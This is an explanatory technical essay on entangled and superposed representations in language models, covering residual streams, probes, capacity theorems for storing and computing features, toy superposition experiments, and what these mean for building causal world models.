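# Entangled representations in large language models and what they mean for causal world models

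## What "entangled" means, and what a causal world model needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each piece, it computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, that holds information about the text so far, such as its language, its tone, and who did what to whom. Roughly, a representation is entangled when it mixes properties that are separate in the world, so that changing one disturbs another. A model can often predict text well without separating these properties. A causal model must also give the right answer when somebody steps in and changes one thing, which is harder, and a number of researchers doubt that such a model can be built on entangled representations. This doubt is hard to assess because "entangled", "world model" and "causal" each have several meanings.

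### How a transformer carries information

Almost all large language models are transformers, and the usual account of how they work internally comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream's width, or number of coordinates, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The width is the same at every layer and limits how much one layer can pass to the next, regardless of how many layers there are.

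Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token's stream to another's. In "the keys to the cabinet", for instance, it can carry the plural of "keys" forward to "cabinet", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. It projects the stream onto a larger set of hidden units, the neurons, typically four for every coordinate of the stream. Each neuron applies a simple nonlinear function to its input, and the block then projects the result back to the stream's width. Both blocks add their output to what is already there:

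h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

Here h(l) is a token's stream as it enters layer l, and the MLP takes the stream as input after attention has added to it. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues show what the layers contribute by imagining a transformer with none. Such a model can use only the current token, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

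Because layers only add, information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. The stream's individual coordinates are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated in the same way, the model would behave identically.

### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and may use, such as "this text is French". Its feature direction is the vector that the network adds to the residual stream when the feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions, that their strengths scale those directions, and that they combine by addition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

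h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d

where f_i(x) is the strength of feature i in input x and w_i is its direction.

To find out whether the stream holds a given property, researchers usually train a probe: a simple classifier or regression that takes a network's activations and predicts the property. A linear probe multiplies the stream by a vector v. Under the hypothesis above, its reading for feature i comes apart into two pieces,

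v·h = (v·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v·w_j) f_j

and the sum on the right is interference, the error that other features cause when their directions overlap with the readout.

A probe's success or failure settles little by itself. Shi and colleagues give a small example where a linear probe fails although the information is there. Two rare features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂ is wrong only when both features are present, but the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either. A probe can also succeed on information that the network doesn't use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a network that holds a perfect copy of some property in a part of its activations that no later layer uses.

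An activation edit, which changes the internal vector during a run, can provide evidence that a network uses a representation. Li and colleagues cite a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had one neuron that tracked sentiment. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

### Four things that "entangled" can mean

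Researchers use "entangled" to describe at least four conditions. These are easy to confuse but have different consequences for someone who wants to change one variable without changing the others.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, say French text and mentions of dogs. This may reflect nothing more than a choice of axes. In an example that Shi and colleagues use, two features lie along the axes of two neurons, and a 45° rotation then turns both directions. They become (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and each neuron now responds to both features. Yet the directions are still perpendicular and no information has gone. An editor who changes one neuron disturbs both features, but an editor who moves along (1, 1)/√2 changes the French feature and nothing else. All that this editor needs is the right axes. (Inside an MLP a rotation is not as harmless as in the residual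 stream, since each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own value. That favours features that line up with neurons, without guaranteeing them.)

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions. If it holds three, 120° apart, adding one unit along any of them lowers the linear readings of the other two by half a unit each. No rotation removes this interference, because rotations preserve angles. The interference is easier to correct when features are rarely active. If only one of the three is active at a time, a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the result is the same as if none were active. Editing one feature therefore has side effects on the features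 that overlap with it, which are small when the overlaps are slight and the features seldom occur together.

A network can mix factors even when it has plenty of room to store them separately. Suppose two blocks sit on a table at positions r and b, and a network stores r + b and r − b. Both positions are recoverable, but raising the stored sum by two while leaving the difference unchanged moves both blocks one unit to the right. The arithmetic resembles that of the rotated neurons, but here we are comparing what the network represents with the variables that generated the data. Even if one neuron encoded only r + b and another only r − b, the network would still mix the factors. An editor who knows the formula can solve for r and b, but usually nobody knows it, and several ways of unmixing may fit the data equally well. Identifiability is the question of whether data and assumptions determine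 the underlying variables, up to harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling.

In a fractured representation, by contrast, a concept that ought to have a single mechanism has several disconnected ones, each at work in different contexts. The term comes from Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. For example, a network's counting is fractured if it counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. They report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. Their full phrase is "fractured entangled representation", because they expect the fragments also to interfere with one another, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a picture also change the foliage behind them.

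Kumar and colleagues concede that such slips become rare in larger models, but they argue that correct output does not show a unified mechanism. They used ordinary gradient descent to train a small network to reproduce a picture of a skull. The picture came from another network, which visitors to a website had bred by selecting images they liked. The two networks' pictures look the same, but the bred network builds its skull from symmetric parts, while the trained one uses an irregular patchwork in which changing any single weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the patchwork is just a tidy representation viewed along the wrong axes, because changes in random directions also distort the picture.

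Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) provide more direct evidence from language models. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, they asked models for the same facts in different formats, such as open questions, fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice. They tracked one model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) during training. In 47.9% of testable cases, the model could already give a fact in one format but not yet in another format where it was otherwise competent. In a similar model, they then searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that support one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy by 29 to 89% for that fact in that format, but by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats or for other facts in the same format.

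Because the search rewarded sets that were specific in this way, it shows that format-specific parts exist, but not that formats share nothing. Elhelo and colleagues find partial overlap, especially for multiple choice and similar formats. Fracture still makes an edit change too little, which is the opposite of the problem overlap causes. A correction may take hold when the user asks an open question but leave the old answer in place when the same question is multiple choice.

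### World models

"World model" has no agreed definition. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table only returns stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows tomorrow's positions. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator of gravity.

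Li and colleagues use a deliberately weak definition of a world model that experiments can test. Take a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera views a living room. The network inside it contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function could extract the same state from the raw input. This condition matters because tables of which words occur near each other already contain a rough geography, so finding latitude in a language model with a probe does not by itself show that the network learned it in this sense. A world model is "emergent" if the state cannot simply be read from the network's output, as sentiment could be in a network built to classify sentiment. It is "causal" if it determines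 some aspect of that output, as the sentiment neuron did. It may also be "local", meaning valid for some inputs only, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will contain only local world models at most.

This definition has two limits. First, it covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, whereas a world model in the fuller sense also represents how states change. Second, "causal" here means that the representation affects the network's output, not that it captures cause and effect in the world. A network could accurately represent which people have their umbrellas open, and use that representation for every prediction, but still give the wrong answer about what happens when they close them.

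### Observing and intervening

The standard tool for that kind of question is the structural causal model, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out for readers in machine learning. It gives each variable an assignment,

X_i := f_i(parents of X_i, U_i)

where the parents are the variable's direct causes and the U_i are independent random influences from outside the model. An intervention, in symbols do(X = x), deletes the assignment for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves every other assignment alone. X no longer depends on its usual causes, while its effects still depend on X.

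An example with three variables shows how intervening differs from observing. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. People open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and, for shade, on 10% of dry ones. The street is wet exactly when it rains. Umbrellas are open on 34% of days (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), and on 27% of days umbrellas are open and it is raining. Someone who sees open umbrellas should therefore expect a wet street with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Now suppose a city official orders everyone to open an umbrella. The assignment for umbrellas becomes "always open", the assignment for rain stays the same, and the probability of a wet street is 30%. In symbols, P(wet | open) ≈ 0.79 and P(wet | do(open)) = 0.30.

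A second model reproduces every frequency in the records exactly but wrongly predicts that the official's order will bring rain. In this model, umbrellas open on 34% of days for no reason and cause rain, with probability 79% when they are open and about 5% when they are closed. As Schölkopf and colleagues note, when there are only two variables and only observational data, no amount of data can show which one causes the other without added assumptions.

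They call a way of splitting up a distribution "entangled" when it doesn't follow the causal direction. Altitude affects the temperature at a weather station, so the causal split is P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude). Between Austria and Switzerland, the distribution of altitudes changes, but the physics connecting altitude to temperature hardly does, so the second factor still applies. If we instead split the distribution as P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature), both factors are likely to change. Of the four meanings above, this is closest to mixed factors, since in both cases a single change in the world shows up in several places in the model.

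All of these examples start with variables that someone has already chosen and measured, such as altitude. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most work on causality also assumes the variables are given. They call the task of finding variables in raw data, such as pixels or text, causal representation learning.

A causal world model is a world model that also predicts correctly when a variable changes from outside. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, distinguish it from a predictor, which gives the likely next observation, and from a representation, which compresses observations into usable variables. Their example is a robot that pushes a red and a blue block around a table. Its model has to turn images into objects with positions and contacts, then predict how those objects respond to an action. Suppose the robot learned from recordings of a human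 operator who pushed the red block only when it was not stuck. Every push in the recordings succeeds, so a good predictor will learn to expect success, and it will be wrong about a robot that pushes at random. According to Kori and Russo, the prediction given an action equals the action's effect only when no unmeasured cause influences both the action and its outcome.

The blocks also show why entanglement seems to threaten causal world models. If the red block slides into the blue one, the blue one moves, and a causal model should represent that effect. But if the model stores only r + b and r − b, an edit meant for the red block may move the blue one without any contact. In both cases, a change in one variable appears to follow a change in the other, but a causal model must include the physical effect and not the artefact of the encoding.

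### The argument, and where it is open to dispute

The argument under examination is that a causal world model is hard to learn on top of a language model's representations. According to the argument, a causal model needs variables that someone can set one at a time, and language models do not keep such variables separate.

Versions of it are common in writing about world models for control. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that in models with entangled representations, intervening on a single action can cause widespread, unstructured changes. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds that without an explicit causal model, the effects of interventions on internal variables are not identifiable, so imagined alternatives can become physically impossible. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects the problem with fracture, noting that two representations can match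 on everything observable but differ under intervention, as the two umbrella models do. None of the three statements is specifically about language models, and the first two mostly concern mixed factors. Evidence of polysemantic neurons in a language model does not by itself support them.

Researchers disagree about whether large language models have entangled representations. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examines how models solve puzzles that depend on an unstated linking concept. Google's Gemma 2 had an identifiable mechanism for that concept at 27 billion parameters but only a weak, noisy form of it at 2 billion, which suggests that larger models separate concepts better. Training may also matter. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained small image networks alongside a second network that rewards regular, compressible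 activations, and the image networks had visibly less fractured representations.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a direction in a model's activations can respond to only one property and still affect others when edited. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and applied sparse autoencoders to two small language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Most of the directions it found responded to only one property. The researchers then edited along the best direction for each property. Average selectivity, the effect on the intended property divided by the summed effects on the others, was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the unintended changes together were typically larger than the intended one.

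Yet when Mueller and colleagues made two edits at once, the effects added up almost perfectly. This weakens the argument that entanglement is an obstacle. If every edit shifts several properties by known amounts, and the shifts add, one can in principle solve for a combination of edits that moves one property and cancels the other shifts, much as one recovers r and b from their sum and difference. The result covers only four properties in artificially generated sentences, so it gives little reason for confidence that this would work at scale. But it does show that a causal model needs variables that someone can recover and set, which is a weaker requirement than variables that already lie on separate directions. Separate directions would not be enough either, since the model in which umbrellas cause rain keeps its two variables perfectly separate and still gives the city official the wrong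 forecast.

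## Theory: why depth does not remove the need to share dimensions

Large language models have dozens of layers, and the later ones might separate what the earlier ones mix. Researchers hoped for this in deep networks before transformers existed. Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in *Representation Learning* (2012), argued that a deep network can reuse one intermediate result in many later ones and build abstract concepts, such as kinds of object, out of simpler ones. They wanted such networks to "disentangle" the factors behind the data. In a photograph, for example, the light source and the shapes of objects jointly produce shadows, and a shadow can be mistaken for the edge of an object. A good representation would separate light from shape and keep the information about both.

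Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) suggests that a factor is something one could change while leaving the others alone, so the entanglement he hoped to remove was the mixing of these factors. He reported the encouraging result that in a network trained on unlabelled Amazon reviews, some hidden units responded mainly to the type of product and others mainly to sentiment. But he also cited an image task that deep networks failed at unless they were given the factors already separated. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012), he and his co-authors had written that it was unclear why some deep networks helped to separate factors, or how far they did so in general. Bengio, Courville and Vincent also left open which training objective would produce this separation.

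### What a layer adds to the residual stream

All the layers of a transformer write to the same residual stream. A model with 50 layers, a width of 4,096 and the usual four MLP neurons per coordinate in each layer has 819,200 neurons, or 200 for every coordinate of the stream. Each neuron writes along its own direction, and at most 4,096 of those directions can be mutually perpendicular. Another layer would add 16,384 neurons but no coordinates, so extra depth increases the number of neuron outputs that share the same dimensions.

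These results don't all have to coexist, since later layers can cancel earlier results and a model can spread information over the streams of several tokens. Whether features must share dimensions depends on how many of them one stream must hold at the same time. In "the keys to the cabinet", the information that "keys" is plural has to stay in the stream from the layer that detects it to the layer that uses it, while the layers in between write their own results into the same vector.

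*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) compares this arrangement to vector symbolic architectures, an older family of systems that represent pairs such as "subject: dog" as high-dimensional vectors and store many pairs by adding the vectors together. Retrieval works well when the vectors are nearly perpendicular and gets worse as they interfere. Dhayalkar suggests that the same interference makes language models confuse variables, but the argument is conceptual and has no experiments to test it.

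Fixed width alone does not tightly limit how much information the stream can hold. If each of 4,096 coordinates could take 256 distinguishable values, the stream could record 32,768 yes-or-no features in any combination, eight per coordinate. But a single neuron in the next layer cannot unpack eight features from the binary digits of one coordinate. The theory of superposition is therefore mostly about how many features a stream can hold in a form that later layers can read.

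A shortage of dimensions explains superposition but not mixed factors, which can persist at any depth because the loss does not penalise them. Leaving aside the normalisation step that most models apply first, the model computes its next-token scores by multiplying the final stream h by a matrix U. If another model stored M·h instead, where M is any invertible matrix, and used U·M⁻¹ as its final matrix, its scores and loss would be the same. A model that stores the positions of the two blocks as r + b and r − b can therefore predict exactly as well as one that stores r and b, at the same width.

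### Two features in one number

In the smallest example of sharing, from Shi and colleagues, two features occupy a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, independently of the other. The next layer can read them with two neurons, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), where the ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the neurons give 1 and 0. If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and they give 0 and 1. The neurons fail only when both features are active, which happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs.

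A linear readout explains only half of the variance in f₁, however rare the features are. By the formula that Shi and colleagues derive, the ReLU readout explains about 95% at this level of sparsity. The linear readout explains half because h is the difference of two independent features, each with a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so h has twice the variance of f₁ and their squared correlation is one half. The best linear estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when f₁ alone is active and −0.45 when f₂ alone is.

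Training a network to minimise average error favours sharing dimensions. If the network stored f₁ perfectly and always output 0 for f₂, its average squared error would be 0.05. Sharing reduces the total for both features to 0.005.

More depth cannot repair the remaining failures. Because h is 0 when both features are active and also when neither is, no later layer can tell the two cases apart unless the information is available elsewhere. This matters more for interventions than for prediction. If someone sets f₁ to 1 on every input, then h = 1 − f₂, which is 0 whenever f₂ is active. The readout now misses f₂ every time it occurs, and the failure rate rises from 0.25% to 5% of inputs. A code that suits the training data can therefore fail under an intervention that combines features that were rarely active together in that data.

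### Many features in thousands of dimensions

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in n dimensions have an overlap (the dot product of their unit vectors) of about 1/√n, with either sign equally likely. At a width of 4,096, this is 1/64. When k other features are active at unit strength, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference has a typical size of √(k/n). At this width, that is 0.125 with 64 other active features and 0.5 with 1,024.

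Whether interference of 0.125 is tolerable depends on how many features the model has to tell apart. Suppose a readout counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. If 1,024 features are active, about 16% of the absent ones will pass this threshold. If 64 are active, only about three in 100,000 will, but in a model with a million features that still means about 30 false alarms alongside the 64 active features. If 32 are active in the same model, we should expect less than one false alarm per hundred inputs.

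A cleverer arrangement of the directions would not reduce the average overlap by much. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for m directions of unit length in n dimensions:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ m(m − n)/n

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least 0.0156, and random directions come within a fraction of a percent of that minimum. The minimum does not depend on the number of layers. A network can still distribute the overlap unevenly, using strongly interfering directions for features that rarely occur together, as in the example with one number, and keeping features that often occur together further apart.

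### How width must grow

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be to hold m features when up to k of them are active at once. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the network stores features by adding up their directions. The second is that a fixed linear readout v_i can recover each feature, so that

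|v_i·h − f_i| < ε

for every feature i and every input with at most k active features, where ε is the error one is willing to accept. Researchers have often treated the two claims as equivalent, but they need different widths. For linear readout, and a fixed ε, Garg and colleagues proved that

- a width of O(k² log m) is enough, and
- a width of Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)) is necessary.

O(…) means "at most a constant times" and Ω(…) means "at least a constant times". Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of O(k log(m/k)) is enough if any decoding method is allowed. The method behind these results, called sparse recovery, roughly speaking searches for the sparsest combination of features that could have produced the observed vector, and it finds that combination exactly.

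In all three formulas, the required width depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm. Squaring the number of features doubles the first width, so a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its width. Width grows much faster with the number of features active at once. Doubling that number roughly quadruples the width needed for linear readout, but only about doubles the width needed for sparse recovery. For k = 100 active features out of m = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, k² log m is about 138,000 for linear readout and k log(m/k) is about 900 for sparse recovery. These figures illustrate how much the required width depends on the decoder and are not estimates for any real model.

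The upper bound comes from choosing feature directions at random. If every overlap between directions is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by at most ε. Random directions have overlaps that small once the width reaches about (k²/ε²) log m.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of directions and readouts. The proof uses a table whose entry in row i and column j is the response of readout i to feature j. Ideally, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But all the information passes through n coordinates, so the table can have at most n linearly independent rows. A theorem by Alon limits how close such a table can come to the ideal. It implies that if n is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Garg and colleagues then use Turán's theorem,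 from graph theory, to show that some feature has at least 2k others that interfere with it this much. At least k of those shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates exactly k such features makes the error larger than ε.

This bound still applies with the ReLU in the one-number example. Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound holds for a readout with a bias and a ReLU when it is used to detect whether a feature is present. If such a readout can separate inputs that have the feature from inputs that lack it, so can the weighted sum inside it, given a suitable threshold. In the one-number example, h > 0.5 already identifies f₁ whenever at most one feature is active. The ReLU gives better estimates of the features' values, but it does not help when both are active.

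Garg and colleagues also show that features can be read accurately even when their directions overlap, as long as each feature's direction overlaps little with the other features' readouts. In one of their examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but both features can be read perfectly because each feature's readout is perpendicular to the other's direction. They even construct codes in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and linear readout still works. These codes need long vectors. If directions and readouts both have lengths close to one, the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular. Finding that two feature directions overlap in a language model therefore does not by itself show that editing one feature disturbs how the model reads the other.

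### Typical inputs and repeated decoding

The k² in these bounds comes from requiring the readout to work for every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, relaxes this. He fixes one set of active features, draws the feature directions at random, and asks how likely it is that any reading is off by more than ε. Without other noise, a width of

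n ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

keeps the probability of failure below δ. The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k², even though the readout is still linear. At a width of 4,096, with a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula allows 26 active features. With the same numbers, the random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof guarantees only three, though it covers all combinations at once.

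The two results are compatible, and Vompa's is probably more relevant for predicting ordinary text, where rare failures are tolerable. For causal questions, the worst case deserves more weight because someone who intervenes may choose a combination that is rare in the training data, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions and support each other's readings most of the time, but to reason about an unusual combination, a model must recover each feature without that help. Vompa's theorem also assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which features are active, whereas training shapes both. He calls the connection with language models speculative.

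Deep networks can get around the limits of linear readout because several layers can decode step by step. A typical sparse-recovery algorithm estimates which features are active, subtracts what they account for, and uses the remainder to correct the estimate. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out algorithms of this kind, and infers that language models could hold features more densely than a single linear step can read. If so, depth would make interference easier to correct and let a network pack its features more tightly instead of separating them.

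A narrow network has no room to run the standard algorithms, which keep a running estimate for each of the m features. Garg and colleagues similarly point out that a next layer with n₂ neurons consists of only n₂ linear readouts, so it cannot extract an exponential number of features one by one and has to combine them as it reads them.

Vompa's experiments give mixed evidence on whether repeated decoding matters in practice. He replaced the activations at layer 18 of the open language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, each built from 32 features. A standard one-step autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. One that picked features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, raised it by only 0.041. But another iterative autoencoder, which corrected all its estimates together, raised it by 0.132 when run for 16 rounds, more than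 the one-step version did. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large activations in language models, which the one-at-a-time method removes first. Its advantage may therefore come more from handling those large values than from recovering features that a linear readout cannot.

### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the features have only had to be stored in the stream. A layer also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog", and this takes far more width than storage does. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that receive a set of yes-or-no features in superposition and must output m new ones, each the logical AND of two inputs. Storing the outputs can take as few as O(log m) neurons, but computing them takes at least Ω(√(m log m)) neurons and Ω(m log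 m) parameters. For a million output features, again leaving out the constants, that is about 20 neurons for storage and about 4,500 for computation.

The proof is a counting argument. Consider a simpler task, in which a network only has to put 1,000 features into a new order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and a network design that can produce any of them needs a different setting of its parameters for each. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500, whereas ten bits are enough to identify which one of 1,000 features is active. The same count for a list of m ANDs gives about m log m bits. A layer of n neurons that reads from n others has n² parameters, so if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least of the order of m log m. Adler and Shavit show that the bound holds even if the network may give wrong answers on a small enough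 fixed share of the test inputs. It follows that n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features, while the number they can store is exponential in n.

This bound assumes a fixed number of layers. Each extra layer adds parameters, so a deeper network can compute more features in total, but its results still have to pass through a stream of the same width.

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the lower bound, with O(√m · log m) neurons. It gives each AND its own random set of neurons, which partly overlaps with the sets for other ANDs. Each of the two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1, so after the ReLU the neurons are active only if both inputs were. Overlap with other sets causes weak stray activity, which the network removes by averaging over the set and rounding the result. Inputs that take part in very many ANDs need a different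 scheme. Because the output is exact, these layers can be stacked without errors building up. But the basic construction handles only two active inputs at a time. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the width by about v·2^v·log m, where v·2^v alone is more than 10,000 for ten active inputs.

Without such cleaning, errors grow from layer to layer. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that even features which a linear classifier separates perfectly may be useless to the next layer. If the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small, there may be no MLP that makes the AND of two such features linearly separable. A successful probe therefore does not guarantee that the network can compute with what the probe found. For features that a linear readout recovers with small error, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that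 compute with layers that correct errors. A network of width n can then emulate a logical circuit of width about n^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, whose depth is any polynomial in n. The circuit has more variables at every step than the network has dimensions, so a deep network can carry out a long computation without ever taking its variables out of superposition.

The same researchers build a one-layer network that computes every pairwise AND of m inputs, about m²/2 outputs, with a width of only about √m. Each neuron checks whether at least two inputs from a random subset are active, and the readout for a given pair averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. This is compatible with Adler and Shavit's lower bound because "all pairs" is one fixed task, while the bound concerns a design that must be able to compute any list of pairs when its parameters are set accordingly. The bound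 therefore need not apply to the particular function that a given language model has learned, which might need a smaller network.

### From possible codes to trained models

These constructions don't show that training would produce such networks. Garg and colleagues choose directions at random, and Adler and Shavit set every weight by hand. There is partial evidence from small networks trained by gradient descent, where Adler and Shavit report that later work found their routing scheme. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on the all-pairs task does not approach the theoretical limits, but its designers restricted only the number of neurons and allowed it many parameters.

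A feature can be readable from a layer even if training did not put it there. Hänni and colleagues prove that a suitable linear readout can recover every pairwise AND of the inputs from a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights. A probe for "French and mentions a dog" could therefore succeed on a layer that has learned nothing. The formulas can also be misleading at realistic sizes. When the m inputs arrive on separate coordinates, the required width of the all-pairs network grows only as the eighth power of log m, but Shi and colleagues point out that this factor is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

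All the theorems start from a given list of features, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Adler and Shavit cite a study that extracted about twelve million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researchers thought the full number was quite likely orders of magnitude higher. If a model represented fewer features than it has dimensions, it would not need to share dimensions. The theorems also assume that few features are active at once. If hundreds were active at every token, the bounds for linear readout would be much harder to meet. Both the total number of features and the number active at once depend on what counts as a feature.

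The capacity results also assume that the network adds up one fixed direction per feature. Shi and colleagues review evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves and that some concepts occupy several dimensions. The capacity formulas do not cover these cases. The results on computation are narrower still, because they deal with yes-or-no features and simple logical functions, and a model of moving blocks needs continuous positions.

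Finally, the theorems assume that the listed features are the right ones. A network could meet every bound with r + b and r − b as two of its features and still mix the factors, or it could store the same fact in two formats that are counted as separate features. The theory therefore gives strong reasons to expect superposition in any model, however deep, that has many more features than dimensions, but it does not establish whether a trained model's features correspond to variables that someone could set one at a time.

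## Small trained networks: when features come to overlap or fracture

A theorem can show that storing many features in few dimensions is possible, but it takes an experiment to find out whether training leads a network to do this. Such experiments are hard to run on language models because nobody has a list of their features. In a small network, researchers can choose the features and then check how the trained network stores each one. Most of this work concerns superposition, and a smaller part concerns fracture, where the evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture.

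### From dedicated to shared dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze n features into m dimensions and then restore them. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back, and b is a bias for each feature. Training minimises the squared error

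L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

in which the importance I_i sets how much an error in feature i counts.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on sparsity. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line, and drops the fifth. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones share only when all features are very sparse. Without the ReLU, the network never shares dimensions and keeps the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

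Two terms in the loss explain the difference. For the network without a ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second penalizes interference, and it always outweighs the gain from adding a feature once there are as many represented features as dimensions. With a ReLU and only one feature active at a time, at full strength, the second term becomes I_j · ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)², which is zero whenever the overlap is negative. Two features that point in opposite directions therefore add nothing to this term unless both are active at once. A slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, but it makes the output for the active feature slightly too low.

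As features become sparser, the best solution jumps from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension, with no intermediate stage. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active on a share p of inputs. Dropping one feature gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4 per input, if the bias fills in that feature's average value. Storing the difference between the two features gives a loss of p²/3. The losses are equal at p = 4/7, and sharing is better below that. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same kind of jump.

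Shi and colleagues also report that when both features are important and often active, the network may give them the same direction, even though they are independent in the data. It then stores only their sum, so no later layer can recover the two values. Tom McGrath found this outcome in an exact calculation for the version without biases.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to other networks. When all features are alike, they form small groups, such as pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, with different groups perpendicular to each other. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their model, and Shi and colleagues point to a different loss function that favours one large group of overlapping directions. The existence of separate regimes seems more robust. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network with equally important features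 and distinguishes three cases: the network represents a few features in perpendicular directions, represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap but still drops some, or represents them all. Dropped features matter for a causal model because nobody can set a variable that the network does not represent.

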